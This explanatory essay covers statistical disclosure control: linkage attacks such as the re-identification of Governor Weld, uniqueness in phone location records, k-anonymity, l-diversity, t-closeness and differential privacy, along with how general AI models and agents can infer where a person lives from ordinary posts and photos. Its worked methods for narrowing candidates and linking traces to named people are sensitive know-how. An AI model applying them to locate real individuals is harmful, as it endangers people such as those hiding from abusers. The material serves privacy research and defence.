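# Inferring Where People Live or Move from Data They Consider Harmless: General-Purpose AI Models and Statistical Disclosure Control

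## What statistical disclosure control is and which data people think hide their location

Statistical disclosure control (SDC) is the body of theory and methods for releasing data about people without revealing confidential facts about any one of them. Statistical offices developed it for censuses and surveys. It mainly addresses what an outsider can learn about an individual from data without names. The same concern now applies to what people post about themselves, because general AI models can read text and photographs.

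Hazel Marsh, an invented person, lives in Lewisham, a borough of south-east London. In one week she shares three things online. The first is a summary of a morning run with the map removed. It still includes the distance, the pace and an elevation profile, which is a line showing how the ground rose and fell. The second is a complaint that her train was late for the third time since Monday. The third is a photograph of a steep street with no sign in view. None of them contains a place name, and Hazel assumes they don't reveal any location. Each is a trace, meaning any data that a person leaves or shares.

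The elevation profile follows real terrain, so anyone with height data for several cities could at least rule out the flat ones and might recognise a particular climb. The complaint reveals less: a language, probably a country, and the fact that Hazel commutes by rail. A well-travelled viewer might name the street in the photograph from its brickwork, plants and road markings, but Hazel took it on a weekend in Porto, so the street would not reveal where she lives.

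### The setting that SDC assumes

A statistical office's job is to publish detailed figures, but it also promises confidentiality to the people who supply the data. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical disclosure control (SDC) as a way to manage that conflict. The oldest branch of SDC protects published tables, and a younger one protects microdata, which are files with one record for each respondent. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) traces the rise of the academic field to the 1980s and after, when researchers gained computers that could process such files, data holders became able to distribute them digitally, and many more organisations, each a possible attacker, came to hold data about individuals. Health services and online retailers now use the same techniques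 on patient and customer records.

Skinner, in *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data*, names four parties. A respondent provides the data. An agency, the custodian, collects them in a table of records and decides what to release. A user wants the release for honest analysis. An intruder, who may be entirely hypothetical, has the same release and tries to learn something about a respondent from it. The custodian's task then looks like a problem in optimisation. Let D be the data without names, f a protective method, and f(D) what the public receives. Let U measure how useful the release is and R how risky. The custodian looks for the method f that

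maximises U(f(D)) subject to R(f(D)) < ε,

where ε is the largest risk the custodian will accept. Skinner is frank that this is mostly a way of thinking. Agencies find it very hard to name any ε other than zero, and under most definitions of risk the only release with zero risk is no release at all.

A custodian can protect data by altering them or by restricting who can use them, approaches Skinner calls safe data and safe setting. In his example of safe data, a national survey file might identify no area with fewer than 100,000 households. The standard safe setting is the research data centre, which Hundepool and colleagues describe as a supervised room inside the statistical office, ideally with no internet connection. Outside researchers analyse detailed records there, and staff check every result before it leaves. Safe Data Access Professionals' *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control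 for Outputs* is a manual for these checks, written by people who manage access to confidential data in government, academia and charities. Small areas are difficult enough to protect that they have separate guidance, Eurostat's *Guidelines for statistical disclosure control methods applied on geo-referenced data* (2025).

Hazel has none of these safeguards. She is both the respondent and the custodian of her data, and she releases whatever she likes without anyone checking it first. Even disclosure control would not cover everything she might care about. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer insist that it protects the confidentiality of data and relates only "indirectly and imperfectly" to the privacy of people.

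### Identity, attributes and general patterns

Identity disclosure means linking a record or trace to a named person. Suppose the company behind Hazel's running app releases a file of anonymous runs. A colleague remembers her saying that she ran 11 kilometres before six on Tuesday, and only one run in the file matches. The colleague now knows which record is hers and can read the rest of it, including where the run began.

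Attribute disclosure means learning a fact about a particular person, such as their home city, with or without learning their name. It occurs, for example, when a stranger reads Hazel's pseudonymous posts and correctly concludes that their author lives in London. Skinner's definition requires an identified individual, while Hundepool and colleagues treat the attribution of a fact as independent of identification. *Measuring Risk*, an online guide to the theory, shows why the wider definition is needed. If a hospital publishes data in which every female patient aged 56 to 60 has cancer, anyone who knows that a neighbour of that age is in the data learns her diagnosis without finding her record. Similarly, if a staff survey shows that everyone at one small site lives in the same postal district, anyone who knows that Hazel works there learns which district she lives in.

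Population inference is a guess about a person drawn from a general pattern that would hold without that person's data. If most people who work at Hazel's office live south of the Thames, guessing that she does too is a population inference, and the guess would be just as good if she had never gone online. The usual term in the SDC literature is inferential disclosure, a broader idea that covers any case where an intruder can estimate some characteristic more accurately with the released data than without it. Skinner's "prediction disclosure" is close to this.

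Statistical offices mostly do not try to prevent such inference, and Hundepool and colleagues give two reasons. First, statistics exist so that people can learn how one thing relates to another, so an office that treated every inference as a disclosure could publish nothing. Second, inferences describe groups and often predict individuals poorly. The Centre for Humanitarian Data likewise says that SDC techniques are not meant to prevent inferential disclosure. Some writers use "attribute disclosure" only for knowledge that is certain and "inferential disclosure" for knowledge that is probable. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer call this a false distinction because every disclosure is subject to error.

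Their objection is strong when applied to location. A reader who places Hazel in London from her phrasing and what she says about trains is applying patterns learned from other people to her own words. It would be odd to call that inference harmless merely because it is only probable. The offices' first reason still holds, since nobody wants to suppress general knowledge such as the fact that Londoners complain about trains. Their second reason is an empirical claim about how well prediction works, and it weakens as predictors improve.

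### Details that single a person out

A quasi-identifier is a detail that does not identify anyone by itself but helps to single a person out when combined with other details. About 300,000 people live in Lewisham, but perhaps only one of them is 34, keeps bees and commutes by rail. *Measuring Risk* warns that in practice any variable in a file could be a quasi-identifier. The best-known defence, k-anonymity, makes such details less precise until at least k records share each combination. *Measuring Risk* classes addresses as direct identifiers, which a custodian deletes at the outset, while Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer list address as a quasi-identifier. An address identifies a household, which can contain several people.

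Whether a detail helps an intruder depends on auxiliary information, which is what the intruder knows or can look up beyond the trace itself. For Hazel's run, it could be a height map of London or, if the intruder is a former flatmate, knowledge of which hill she hates. Custodians try to plan for this by writing disclosure scenarios, which describe the outside files an intruder might hold, such as an electoral roll, and how those files could link to the release.

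The field usually treats where someone lives as non-sensitive, which doesn't fit Hazel's case. *Measuring Risk*, for example, describes place of residence as a non-sensitive variable that matters because it can help an intruder find a record containing something confidential, such as income or illness. For someone hiding from a former partner, place of residence is itself the confidential information, and all the other data can help an intruder find it.

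### Which location an intruder is after

"Finding where someone is" can mean identifying their country, home city, borough or district, or address, in order of increasing precision, and these tasks differ greatly in difficulty. It can also mean recovering a route, which passes through many places and need not start at home. Hazel might drive to a park before running, but if she sets out from her front door, anyone who recovers the whole route has also come close to her address. Harm grows unevenly as the location becomes more precise, because knowing that Hazel lives in London is almost useless to a stalker until he also learns her street, which tells him nearly everything.

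The place where a photograph was taken may also differ from where the photographer lives. Hazel took a picture in Porto, well over a thousand kilometres from her home. If she had photographed the view from her bedroom window, the two locations would be the same. A series of photographs may indicate where someone lives, because people photograph what is near them, but correctly locating one photograph shows only where the camera was.

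Test designers have to choose which of these locations counts as the correct answer. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both. For photographs, the correct answer is the geotag, the coordinates stored with the image, which the testers hide from the model. For written posts, it is the author's home, which Anthropic defines as the centre of the small cluster of points from which the person sent the largest share of their messages. This definition is sensible, but it can mistake a workplace for a home if someone posts mostly from work.

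### How testers score a guess

The simplest measure is accuracy over a fixed list. The tester supplies, say, ten cities, the system picks one for each trace, and accuracy is the share of correct picks. The right comparison is usually the base-rate guess, which is the best guess available without the trace. Random picking would average 10%, but people are not spread evenly over cities. If 40 of every 100 runners in the test live in the largest city, naming that city every time scores 40%, so a system with 45% accuracy has gained only five percentage points from reading the data. Similarly, anyone who answers "London" for every British account will be right about Hazel without reading any of her posts.

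When a system can guess any point on Earth, testers measure distance error, the distance between the guessed and true locations. They usually report the median, or middle value, because one very bad guess can greatly inflate the mean. Suppose a system guesses the homes of five people and misses by 0.6, 4, 18, 240 and 5,600 kilometres. The median is 18 kilometres, but the mean is about 1,170, nearly all of it from one guess on the wrong continent. However, the median would still be 18 if the closest guess had identified the exact house, so it can fail to show who is most at risk.

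For that reason, testers also report the share of guesses that fall within a set radius of the true location. In the example, the guess is within 1 kilometre for one person in five and within 25 kilometres for three in five. A circle with a 25-kilometre radius covers more area than Greater London, so a guess within that distance effectively identifies only the city. A circle with a 1-kilometre radius is about the size of a neighbourhood, but at 5,000 residents per square kilometre it contains almost 16,000 people, so the intruder still has to narrow the search. A closer guess does not always give the right place name either. One that misses Hazel's flat by 800 metres may land in the next borough, while one that misses by four kilometres may land in the right one.

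Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation* counts a person as a miss at every distance if the model declined or failed to locate them. Leaving refusals out would reward a model for answering only the easy cases. But when refusals count as misses, a low score may result more from refusals than from inability.

Distance error, like accuracy, needs to be compared with a base-rate guess. Anthropic's collection of posts leans towards New York, so the company reports the error from answering "New York City" for everybody alongside the models' errors. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell how much a low median error is due to information in the posts and how much to the make-up of the sample.

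### General-purpose models and models trained for one task

A purpose-trained classifier learns one location task from labelled examples. To build one for Hazel's runs, someone would collect thousands of elevation profiles from known cities and train a model to match each profile to its city. The model might do this very well, but it would accept only elevation profiles and output only the cities it was trained on. If Hazel moved to a town that wasn't among them, the model would still assign her to one of those cities.

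A general-purpose model is an AI model that processes text and images and was not trained specifically to find locations. Its ability to infer places comes from broad training on text and pictures. It can use Hazel's complaint, photograph and run summary together, name any place in the world, and give reasons in ordinary language. The intruder needs no labelled data or skill in building models, which removes most of the effort of using a classifier. A general-purpose model may still do worse than a classifier at a narrow task. For example, a model that is good at locating street scenes may not be good at inferring a location from a column of heights.

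A general-purpose model is an agent when it uses tools such as web search over many steps. Scores for a model alone and for one with tools measure different things. Anthropic's photograph test allows no tools, so it measures what the model can recognise unaided, while its test on written posts adds a search tool. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, similarly distinguish between a model as "inference engine", which deduces a private fact from innocuous data, and a model as "search engine", which gathers facts that are already public but scattered. A model acts as an inference engine when it works out from Hazel's phrasing that she is a Londoner, and as a search engine when it finds her name and borough in the published results of a ten-kilometre race. Hiding the map on her run would not prevent that search.

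## How released records are linked to people

In a linkage attack, an intruder joins a file without names to a second file that has them, using details that appear in both. The best-known case comes from Massachusetts in the 1990s. The state's Group Insurance Commission bought health insurance for about 135,000 state employees and family members, and it held nearly a hundred items of data on each medical encounter. It released the data without names, believing this made them anonymous. It gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry.

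In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes how she linked that file to people. She paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of the state's governor, William Weld. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. The medical file also contained the last three, so they served as the quasi-identifiers. Six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code. A medical record with that birth date, sex and ZIP code therefore appeared to be his, and it listed diagnoses, procedures and medications.

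In every linkage attack, the intruder obtains the release and a file with names, finds the columns they share, looks for a combination of values that appears in both, and then checks that nobody else fits. The voter list used to identify Weld was too incomplete for that last check. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) estimates that Cambridge had about 99,400 residents at the time, while the list held 54,805 names, or 55% of the population. A man who had never registered to vote could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code without appearing on the list.

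### Unique in the file and unique in the population

Let F be the number of people in the population who share a combination of values. If an intruder finds a record with that combination and knows nothing else, each of the F people is equally likely to be its subject, so a guess at one of them is right with probability 1/F. A person is population unique when F = 1. A record is sample unique when no other record in the file has the same values. The intruder can check whether a record is sample unique by searching the file, but F depends on people who may not be in it.

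A record that is unique in the released file may not be unique in the population. Suppose ten people in a city share a combination of attributes and the file covers a random tenth of the population. If one of the ten is in the file, the chance that the other nine are all missing is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The record then looks unique, but a guess at its owner has only a 10% chance of being right. If just two people share the combination, the record looks unique 90% of the time, and a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

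Barth-Jones applies this reasoning to Weld. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in his ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared his birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. This figure is somewhat too low, because the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. About 35% of Cambridge's adults were not on the list. If that share held for men of 50, only about 61 unregistered men could have shared Weld's birthday, and the chance that he was the only match rises to about 85%, which is still well short of proof.

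News coverage made the match secure. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and a diagnosis of influenza, which anyone could compare with the record. Barth-Jones concludes that linking to the voter list was neither necessary nor sufficient to identify him.

Weld's case also differed from a typical one because an intruder could expect him to be in the file. He was a state employee, and it was widely known that he had been in hospital. When an intruder is sure that the target is in the file and only one record fits, that record is the target's, however many people outside the file share the same values. Sample uniqueness is therefore enough for Hazel's colleague to identify her record, because he knows that she uses the running app and ran before six on Tuesday. An intruder who doesn't know whether the target is in the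 file also has to consider F.

Researchers dispute how many people are as exposed as Weld was. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, were probably unique on ZIP code, sex and birth date. Philippe Golle later put the figure at about 63%, as cited by Barth-Jones. For Cambridge, Barth-Jones estimates that some 45,000 adults were unique on those details, but that only about 29,000 of them, or 29% of all residents, were also on the voter list. Of those 29,000, only people who were also in the insurance file were at risk from this attack.

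### k-anonymity and its bound of 1/k

Sweeney's remedy is k-anonymity, which leaves no record sample unique because at least k records share each combination of quasi-identifier values. Let f be the number of records that share a given combination. If each record belongs to a different person, the population must contain at least as many people with that combination as the file does, so

F ≥ f ≥ k, and therefore 1/F ≤ 1/f ≤ 1/k.

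An intruder who knows that the target is in the file picks the right record with probability 1/f. An intruder who starts from a record and doesn't know who is in the file picks the right person with probability 1/F. Neither probability can exceed 1/k, which is 20% when k is 5.

Sweeney's example table, with eleven patients and k = 2, replaces birth dates with birth years and the last digit of each ZIP code with an asterisk. Every patient then shares race, birth year, sex and shortened ZIP code with at least one other. But in two of the table's five groups, all the patients have the same complaint, so attribute disclosure is still possible. A later refinement called l-diversity is meant to prevent this.

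The bound also depends on the data holder choosing the right quasi-identifiers. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the holder can tell which details also appear in outside sources. If the holder misjudges, people are less anonymous than k implies. The assumption is reasonable for a table with birth date, sex and ZIP code, but much harder to defend for a record of someone's movements, because any place and hour in it could also be known to a neighbour or colleague, or recorded in a photograph.

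Movement data can also break the rule of one record per person. If Hazel's running app released one row per run, ten rows with the same start point and distance could all be hers. The file would then pass a naive check for k = 10 without protecting her.

### Counting candidates

The way that ordinary details add up is easiest to see by counting. Suppose an intruder wants to find the author of an anonymous blog in a city of 1,000,000 people. The posts reveal that the author lives in a district with 1 in 50 of the city's residents, commutes on a railway line that 1 in 20 people use, is in an age band that covers 1 in 10, and is a woman. If these details are independent, the expected number of people who fit is

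1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 50.

A guess at this point has about a 2% chance of being right. If the author then mentions that she speaks Portuguese, which 1 in 100 people in the city do, the expected number of people who match falls to 0.5.

The post's author fits the description herself, so F is at least 1, and the 0.5 is in effect the expected number of other people who fit. The chance that there are none is e^(−0.5), about 61%. Averaged over the possible numbers of others, the probability of a correct match is (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.5, about 79%. A detail that 10,000 residents share has therefore raised the intruder's chance from 2% to 79%. No single detail identified her, and none would look dangerous to her as she wrote the post.

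The multiplication is only valid when the details are independent, and details about where people live and travel usually aren't. Each step should multiply by the fraction of the remaining candidates who match the detail, which can be very different from the fraction in the whole city. If the railway line runs through the author's district and half the residents there use it, learning that she takes it removes only half the candidates. If the line is on the other side of the city and only 1 in 500 people in her district use it, the same fact removes nearly all of them.

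| Detail added | Independent | Line serves the district | Line is across the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Uses the railway line | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40 |
| Is in the age band | 100 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Is a woman | 50 | 500 | 2 |
| Speaks Portuguese | 0.5 | 5 | 0.02 |

An intruder might estimate how rare a combination of traits is by multiplying the citywide share of each trait. This makes the intruder overconfident about identifying people with typical combinations, and it understates how easy it is to find people with unusual ones.

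### Four points in a phone record

Phone companies hold this kind of detail in bulk because they record the place and hour of each connection to an antenna. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of such records for 1.5 million people. The records gave location only to the nearest antenna and time only to the hour, and they identified each phone by a random number instead of a name.

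The design was simple. The researchers drew a representative sample of traces, picked points at random from each one, and counted how many points it took before no other trace in the file contained them all. Four points were enough for 95% of the traces. The most stubborn trace needed eleven, according to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*

De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution, so making the data ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by only about a fifth. MIT News reports that half the people were still unique when the time was known only to within 15 hours, or the place only to within a group of 15 neighbouring masts. By the one-tenth rule, blurring one of these would leave about 72% of people unique and blurring both about 55%, so the reported half probably refers to blurring both. *There goes Wally*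 (2018), a separate study of large-scale traces, also concludes that blurring time and place is not sufficient by itself.

The counting example shows why the decline is slow. Blurring a point makes it match more people, but combining several points still narrows the match quickly. If each blurred point fits 1 person in 30 and the points are independent, four of them together fit about 1 person in 810,000.

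### Does a bigger file hide people?

A file of 1.5 million people is still only a sample of most countries' populations. Critics of this research argued that the high uniqueness was an artefact of small files and that people would no longer stand out in a large enough one. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a file of some 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tried to measure this gap between sample and population uniqueness.

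One study used three months of phone records for one million people to measure how the share who could be singled out changed as the sample grew. Three known points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000. In the full file, two points singled out 69% of people, three singled out 93%, and four singled out 98%.

They also tested El Emam's method on the same data. The method treats everyone in the large file as either truly unique or the exact double of one other person. Let a be the share who are truly unique, and draw a fifth of the file. The truly unique stay unique, and a person with a double will look unique if the double is left out, which happens four times in five. The sample should then show uniqueness of

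a + (1 − a) × 0.8.

With two known points, 86% of people in a sample of 200,000 were unique, from which the method estimates 30% for the full million. The measured figure was about 70%. The method underestimates because people who move like someone else tend to move like several others too, so they don't look unique even in the smaller sample. Farzanehfar and colleagues prove that the method always returns the lowest estimate the sample allows.

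For files of more than a million people, they had to rely on a model that generates artificial traces from the hours when phones are active, the number of records per person, the way visits concentrate on a few favourite places, and the map of antennas. Its results closely matched the measured values up to one million people. At 60 million, roughly the population of a large European country, the model's estimate of four-point uniqueness is 93%.

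That figure is an estimate, and the result they proved is weaker. Uniqueness falls ever more slowly as a file grows, so its curve cannot drop below a straight line that continues the slope measured near one million people. With four points, this line gives uniqueness of at least 73% at 20 million people and at least 22% at 60 million. With five points, it gives at least 87% at 60 million. The proof assumes that traces are independent draws from one common pattern, but families and colleagues who travel together violate this assumption to some extent. When the researchers varied the model's inputs in 63 ways for a file of 20 million, four-point uniqueness averaged 88%, with a low of 43%. The level is therefore uncertain, but no value in that range is close to El Emam's 1%.

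The researchers also used the model to test directly how dependence in the data affects uniqueness. When they replaced each person's cluster of neighbouring antennas with antennas from all over the country, the model overestimated uniqueness. Real people's places lie close together, so a second known place helps an intruder identify someone less than a random place would. Shuffling which place went with which hour made little difference.

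### Home and work

An intruder is more likely to know the places where someone spends most of the day than the random points that are convenient for experiments. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* therefore treats a phone user's most visited locations as the quasi-identifiers. The top two are usually home and workplace.

In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge examined how many American workers share the same pair of home and work locations. They used US Census Bureau data on 103 million workers in 42 states, which recorded homes and workplaces by census block, often a single street block in a city. The Bureau releases only a synthetic version of this data, in which it generates homes statistically to preserve the overall pattern of who commutes where. Three independently generated versions gave nearly identical results.

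A worker's anonymity set is the group of workers with the same home area and the same work area. When both areas were census blocks, the median set size was 1, so at least half of workers were the only person with their combination of home and work blocks. When both were census tracts, which have roughly as many people as ZIP codes, the median was 21. At the tract level, about 7% of workers were in a set of one or two people, and 24% were in a set of five or fewer. When both areas were counties, the median was 34,980.

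Knowing both places was far more revealing than knowing either one. An intruder who knew only a worker's home tract would usually have more than a thousand candidates, since the median tract was home to 1,479 of the workers. If people chose workplaces without regard to where they lived, the expected number of workers sharing a particular home tract and work tract, each of average size, would be about 0.03. The actual median was 21 because people take jobs near home and follow the same few commuting routes. Golle and Partridge found that people who worked outside their home tract or county were easier to identify, because far fewer others matched their home and work locations. Most workers (94%) worked outside their home tract, but only 44% worked outside their home county.

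Unlike the phone studies, this one covers nearly the whole population of interest, so a set of one here is close to true population uniqueness. The paper's advice implies that, to protect people whose home and workplace can both be deduced, a custodian has to blur locations to the county level, which is too coarse for most uses of location data.

Real phone records locate people less precisely than the census blocks do. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes earlier work by Zang and colleagues, in which an intruder with home and work addresses for comparison could identify up to 35% of a network's users from their two most visited masts.

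### Unique is not yet named

In the phone study by de Montjoye and colleagues, 95% of people were unique, but the researchers named none of them. MIT News notes that nothing in the file connected a phone's random number to its owner.

How much a trace's uniqueness helps an intruder depends on whether he starts with a person or a trace. If he starts with a person, he already has the name. Hazel's colleague might know four places and times at which she used her phone, find the only trace that contains all four, and read off the rest of her year. The four-point result measures this attack. An intruder who starts with a trace knows only that it differs from all the others. To link it to Hazel, he needs a second source that gives names and records some of the same places. That source has to include Hazel and everyone else who fits the trace, and its entries have to be accurate and current. The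 voter list in Cambridge was cheap and official, but it omitted almost half the city's residents.

The experiment makes identification easier than it would be even for the colleague, because its four points came from the trace itself and so were always correct and always present in the file. A real sighting helps only if the phone connected to the network in that hour, and witnesses misremember times. But false matches should be fairly rare when the sightings are accurate. If 95% of people have four points that nobody else's trace contains, a similar person who isn't in the file would match someone in it by accident only about one time in twenty.

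Golle and Partridge acknowledge that there may be no directory linking a unique pair of places to a name. They assume that if such a link exists, someone will find it, because a custodian cannot know what data an intruder holds. That assumption is sensible for deciding what to release, but it makes their figures an upper limit on how many people could be identified rather than a forecast. Farzanehfar and colleagues blur this distinction when they compare their lower bound of 22% with the 5% re-identification risk that the Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. The two numbers measure the same thing only if an intruder holds four correct points on everyone.

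Attempts to identify people used to succeed far less often than was theoretically possible. In 2007, John Krumm tried to name 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data and succeeded with about 5%. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) argue in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* that intruders were limited by the human effort required, not by a lack of uniqueness in the data. A skilled analyst needed hours for each target to connect coordinates to a real person and check the result.

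## How an attribute is inferred without naming anyone

The bound of 1/k limits how confidently an intruder can pick out one record, but not what he can learn from several records he can't tell apart. Suppose the company behind Hazel's running app releases a file with one row per runner, giving each runner's age band, sex, usual running hour and home borough. The file is k-anonymous with k = 5, and Hazel's colleague, who knows she is in it, finds five rows that fit her. All five list Lewisham as the home borough, so he knows for certain that she lives there, although he can't tell which row is hers.

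Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity*. They estimate how often it would work on a file of 60,000 people whose confidential attribute has three possible values, such as three diseases. Putting people in groups of five gives about 12,000 groups. If the values are equally common and unrelated to the quasi-identifiers, the chance that all five people in a group share the same value is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. About 148 groups would then contain a single value, exposing the roughly 740 people in them.

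The problem is probably worse for home boroughs than for diseases, because quasi-identifiers such as a workplace or a railway line correlate with where people live. If each member of a group of five has an 80% chance of living in a particular borough, all five live there in about a third of such groups.

### l-diversity and t-closeness

The remedy that Machanavajjhala and colleagues propose is l-diversity. A file is l-diverse if every group of records with the same quasi-identifier values contains at least l "well-represented" values of the confidential attribute. The simplest version just counts distinct values, which is weak. Four runners in Lewisham and one in Bromley would count as 2-diverse, yet a guess of Lewisham would be right for 80% of them. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a group divides among its values. If p_s is the share of the group with value s, the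 rule is

−Σ p_s log p_s ≥ log l.

The group with four runners in Lewisham reaches only l = 1.65 by this measure, so it fails a requirement of 2.

l-diversity also offers some protection against an intruder with auxiliary information. If a group contains three boroughs in similar numbers, he needs two separate facts to rule out two of them and be certain of the third. The custodian doesn't have to guess which facts he holds, only roughly how many. However, he can learn a good deal without ruling anything out. Machanavajjhala and colleagues derive what he should believe about a person in the group. Let n_s be the number of people in the group who live in borough s. Let w_s compare how common s is among people exactly like the target with how common it is among everyone who fits the group's broader description. The probability that the target lives in s is then

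n_s w_s / Σ n_r w_r,

where the sum runs over all the boroughs r in the group. Suppose two of the five runners live in Lewisham, two in Greenwich and one in Croydon. From the counts alone, the chance that Hazel lives in Lewisham is 40%. The colleague also knows her exact age and job. If people like her are twice as likely as the wider group to live in Lewisham and half as likely to live in either of the others, the chance rises to 4/5.5, or 73%.

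Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, point out that a group can be diverse and still reveal too much. In their example, 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as a group with two values can be, but everyone in it appears to have a 50% chance of infection. A group with 49 positive results and one negative is exactly as diverse as one with 49 negative and one positive, but its members appear to have a 98% chance of infection rather than 2%. Li and colleagues also show that different values can be too similar. A group whose members have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but anyone who knows that Bob is in it learns that he has a stomach problem. A group whose members live in Lewisham, Greenwich and Bromley is also 3-diverse, but it reveals that they all live in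 south-east London.

Under t-closeness, the distribution of the confidential attribute in each group must lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole file. This distance is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the share of people moved from one value of the attribute to another, multiplied by the distance between the two values.

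This measure suits locations well because it can use the actual distances between places. Suppose a company's staff live in equal numbers in six towns, ten kilometres apart along a railway. One group in its file has one person in each of the first three towns, and another has one person in each of the first, third and fifth. Both groups are 3-diverse. To match the distribution of the whole staff, people in the first group would have to move an average of 15 kilometres, and those in the second only 5 kilometres. A limit of 10 kilometres would therefore reject the first group, whose members can all be placed towards one end of the line.

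Li and colleagues explain their choice by following how an observer's belief about Bob changes. The observer starts with some belief, revises it after learning how common each value is in the whole file, and revises it again after finding Bob's group. t-closeness limits only the last change. Li and colleagues treat the overall distribution as public because a custodian who releases the file at all intends people to learn it. However, the limit also hides how the attribute varies with age, job or neighbourhood, which is often what a researcher wants to study.

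### Dalenius's aim and why useful data cannot meet it

The Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius had set a much stricter aim in 1977: nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. In 2006, Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no method can guarantee this for a useful release.

In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is confidential, and a database reveals the average heights of women of different nationalities. An intruder knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but he can work out her height only once he sees the average. He can do this even if Gross isn't in the database, so removing her record would not help.

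The same thing can happen with locations. Suppose Hazel once wrote that her borough has more beekeepers than any other in London. A reader who doesn't know which borough that is learns little from this. If a city office then publishes the number of beekeepers in each borough, that reader can look up which one she lives in. The office has published a harmless table, and it may never have held any data about Hazel.

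The proof generalises the example by constructing a fact that reveals the attribute only when combined with the release. In a simplified version, suppose London's 32 boroughs are numbered from 0 to 31, and Hazel's borough, Lewisham, is 22. Someone who knows her borough and a count that the office is about to publish, say 48,213, divides the count by 32 and keeps the remainder, 21. He adds 21 to 22, subtracts 32 because the total is above 31, and writes down 11. This note reveals almost nothing to a reader who can't predict the count to within a few dozen. Once the count is public, anyone with the note can reverse the sum and recover 22. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives a fuller proof that also covers releases with added noise, using a coding method that tolerates small errors in the published figures.

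Encryption seems to achieve something close to Dalenius's aim, since an eavesdropper learns nothing from a well-encrypted message. This works because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. But with a database, the honest analyst and the intruder receive the same figures, so figures that inform the analyst also inform the intruder.

Dwork and Naor concede that the adversary in their proof is "arguably contrived", and they warn against concluding that disclosure control is pointless. Their proof shows that some damaging piece of auxiliary information exists for every useful release, but not that anyone has it. For locations, though, people often supply such information themselves. They mention that their town has a famous market or that their street is the steepest in the city, and someone with a published list or map can use those remarks to identify the place.

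### Differential privacy

If a person may be harmed whether or not they take part in a study, a data custodian can still promise that taking part adds little to the harm. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums. The insurer would have done so even if Mary had stayed out of the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. The finding may also help her by leading her to join a programme to stop smoking.

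Differential privacy turns this into a condition on how a custodian produces a release. A randomised procedure K gives ε-differential privacy if

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for every pair of data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's data, and for every set S of possible results. K is whatever turns the data into published output, including any random noise. D₁ might be the running company's full file and D₂ the same file without Hazel. S could be "the published count for Lewisham is above 4,000", and Pr is the probability over the random choices that K makes. The privacy parameter ε, a different quantity from the custodian's risk limit in the optimisation problem earlier, sets how much one person can matter. At ε = 0 the inequality forces both probabilities to be equal, so the output can't depend on the data at all. At ε = 0.1, including Hazel can make a result at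 most 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1 at most 2.72 times. The rule applies in both directions, so leaving her out has the same limits.

The inequality compares probabilities by their ratio because a limit on their difference could allow a procedure that always makes someone's record public. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, consider a procedure that publishes one person's record, chosen at random, in full. In a file of a million people, changing Hazel's data would alter the probability of any result by no more than one in a million, so a limit on the difference could allow it. The ratio rule forbids it because a record that could never appear without Hazel in the file must never appear with her in it.

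Custodians usually meet the condition by adding noise. One person can change a count by at most 1, so Dwork's method adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the company might publish 3,991 runners in a borough that has 4,000. That error hardly matters to a planner, but the same noise makes a count of one meaningless. Repeated questions weaken the protection because the values of ε add up, so ten answers separately protected at ε = 0.1 guarantee only ε = 1 in total.

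Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, translate ε into what an intruder can come to believe. They assume that he already knows everyone else's data, so that anything he learns from the release is about the target alone. If he starts with probability p that the target is in the data, his probability after seeing the release must lie between

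p / (p + (1 − p)e^ε) and p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)).

In one example, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee will give a negative answer in a staff survey. With ε = 0.1, the published summary leaves that belief between 48% and 52%. With ε = 1 the range would be 27% to 73%, and with ε = 5 it would be about 1% to 99%. A release with a large ε can therefore satisfy differential privacy and still offer almost no protection.

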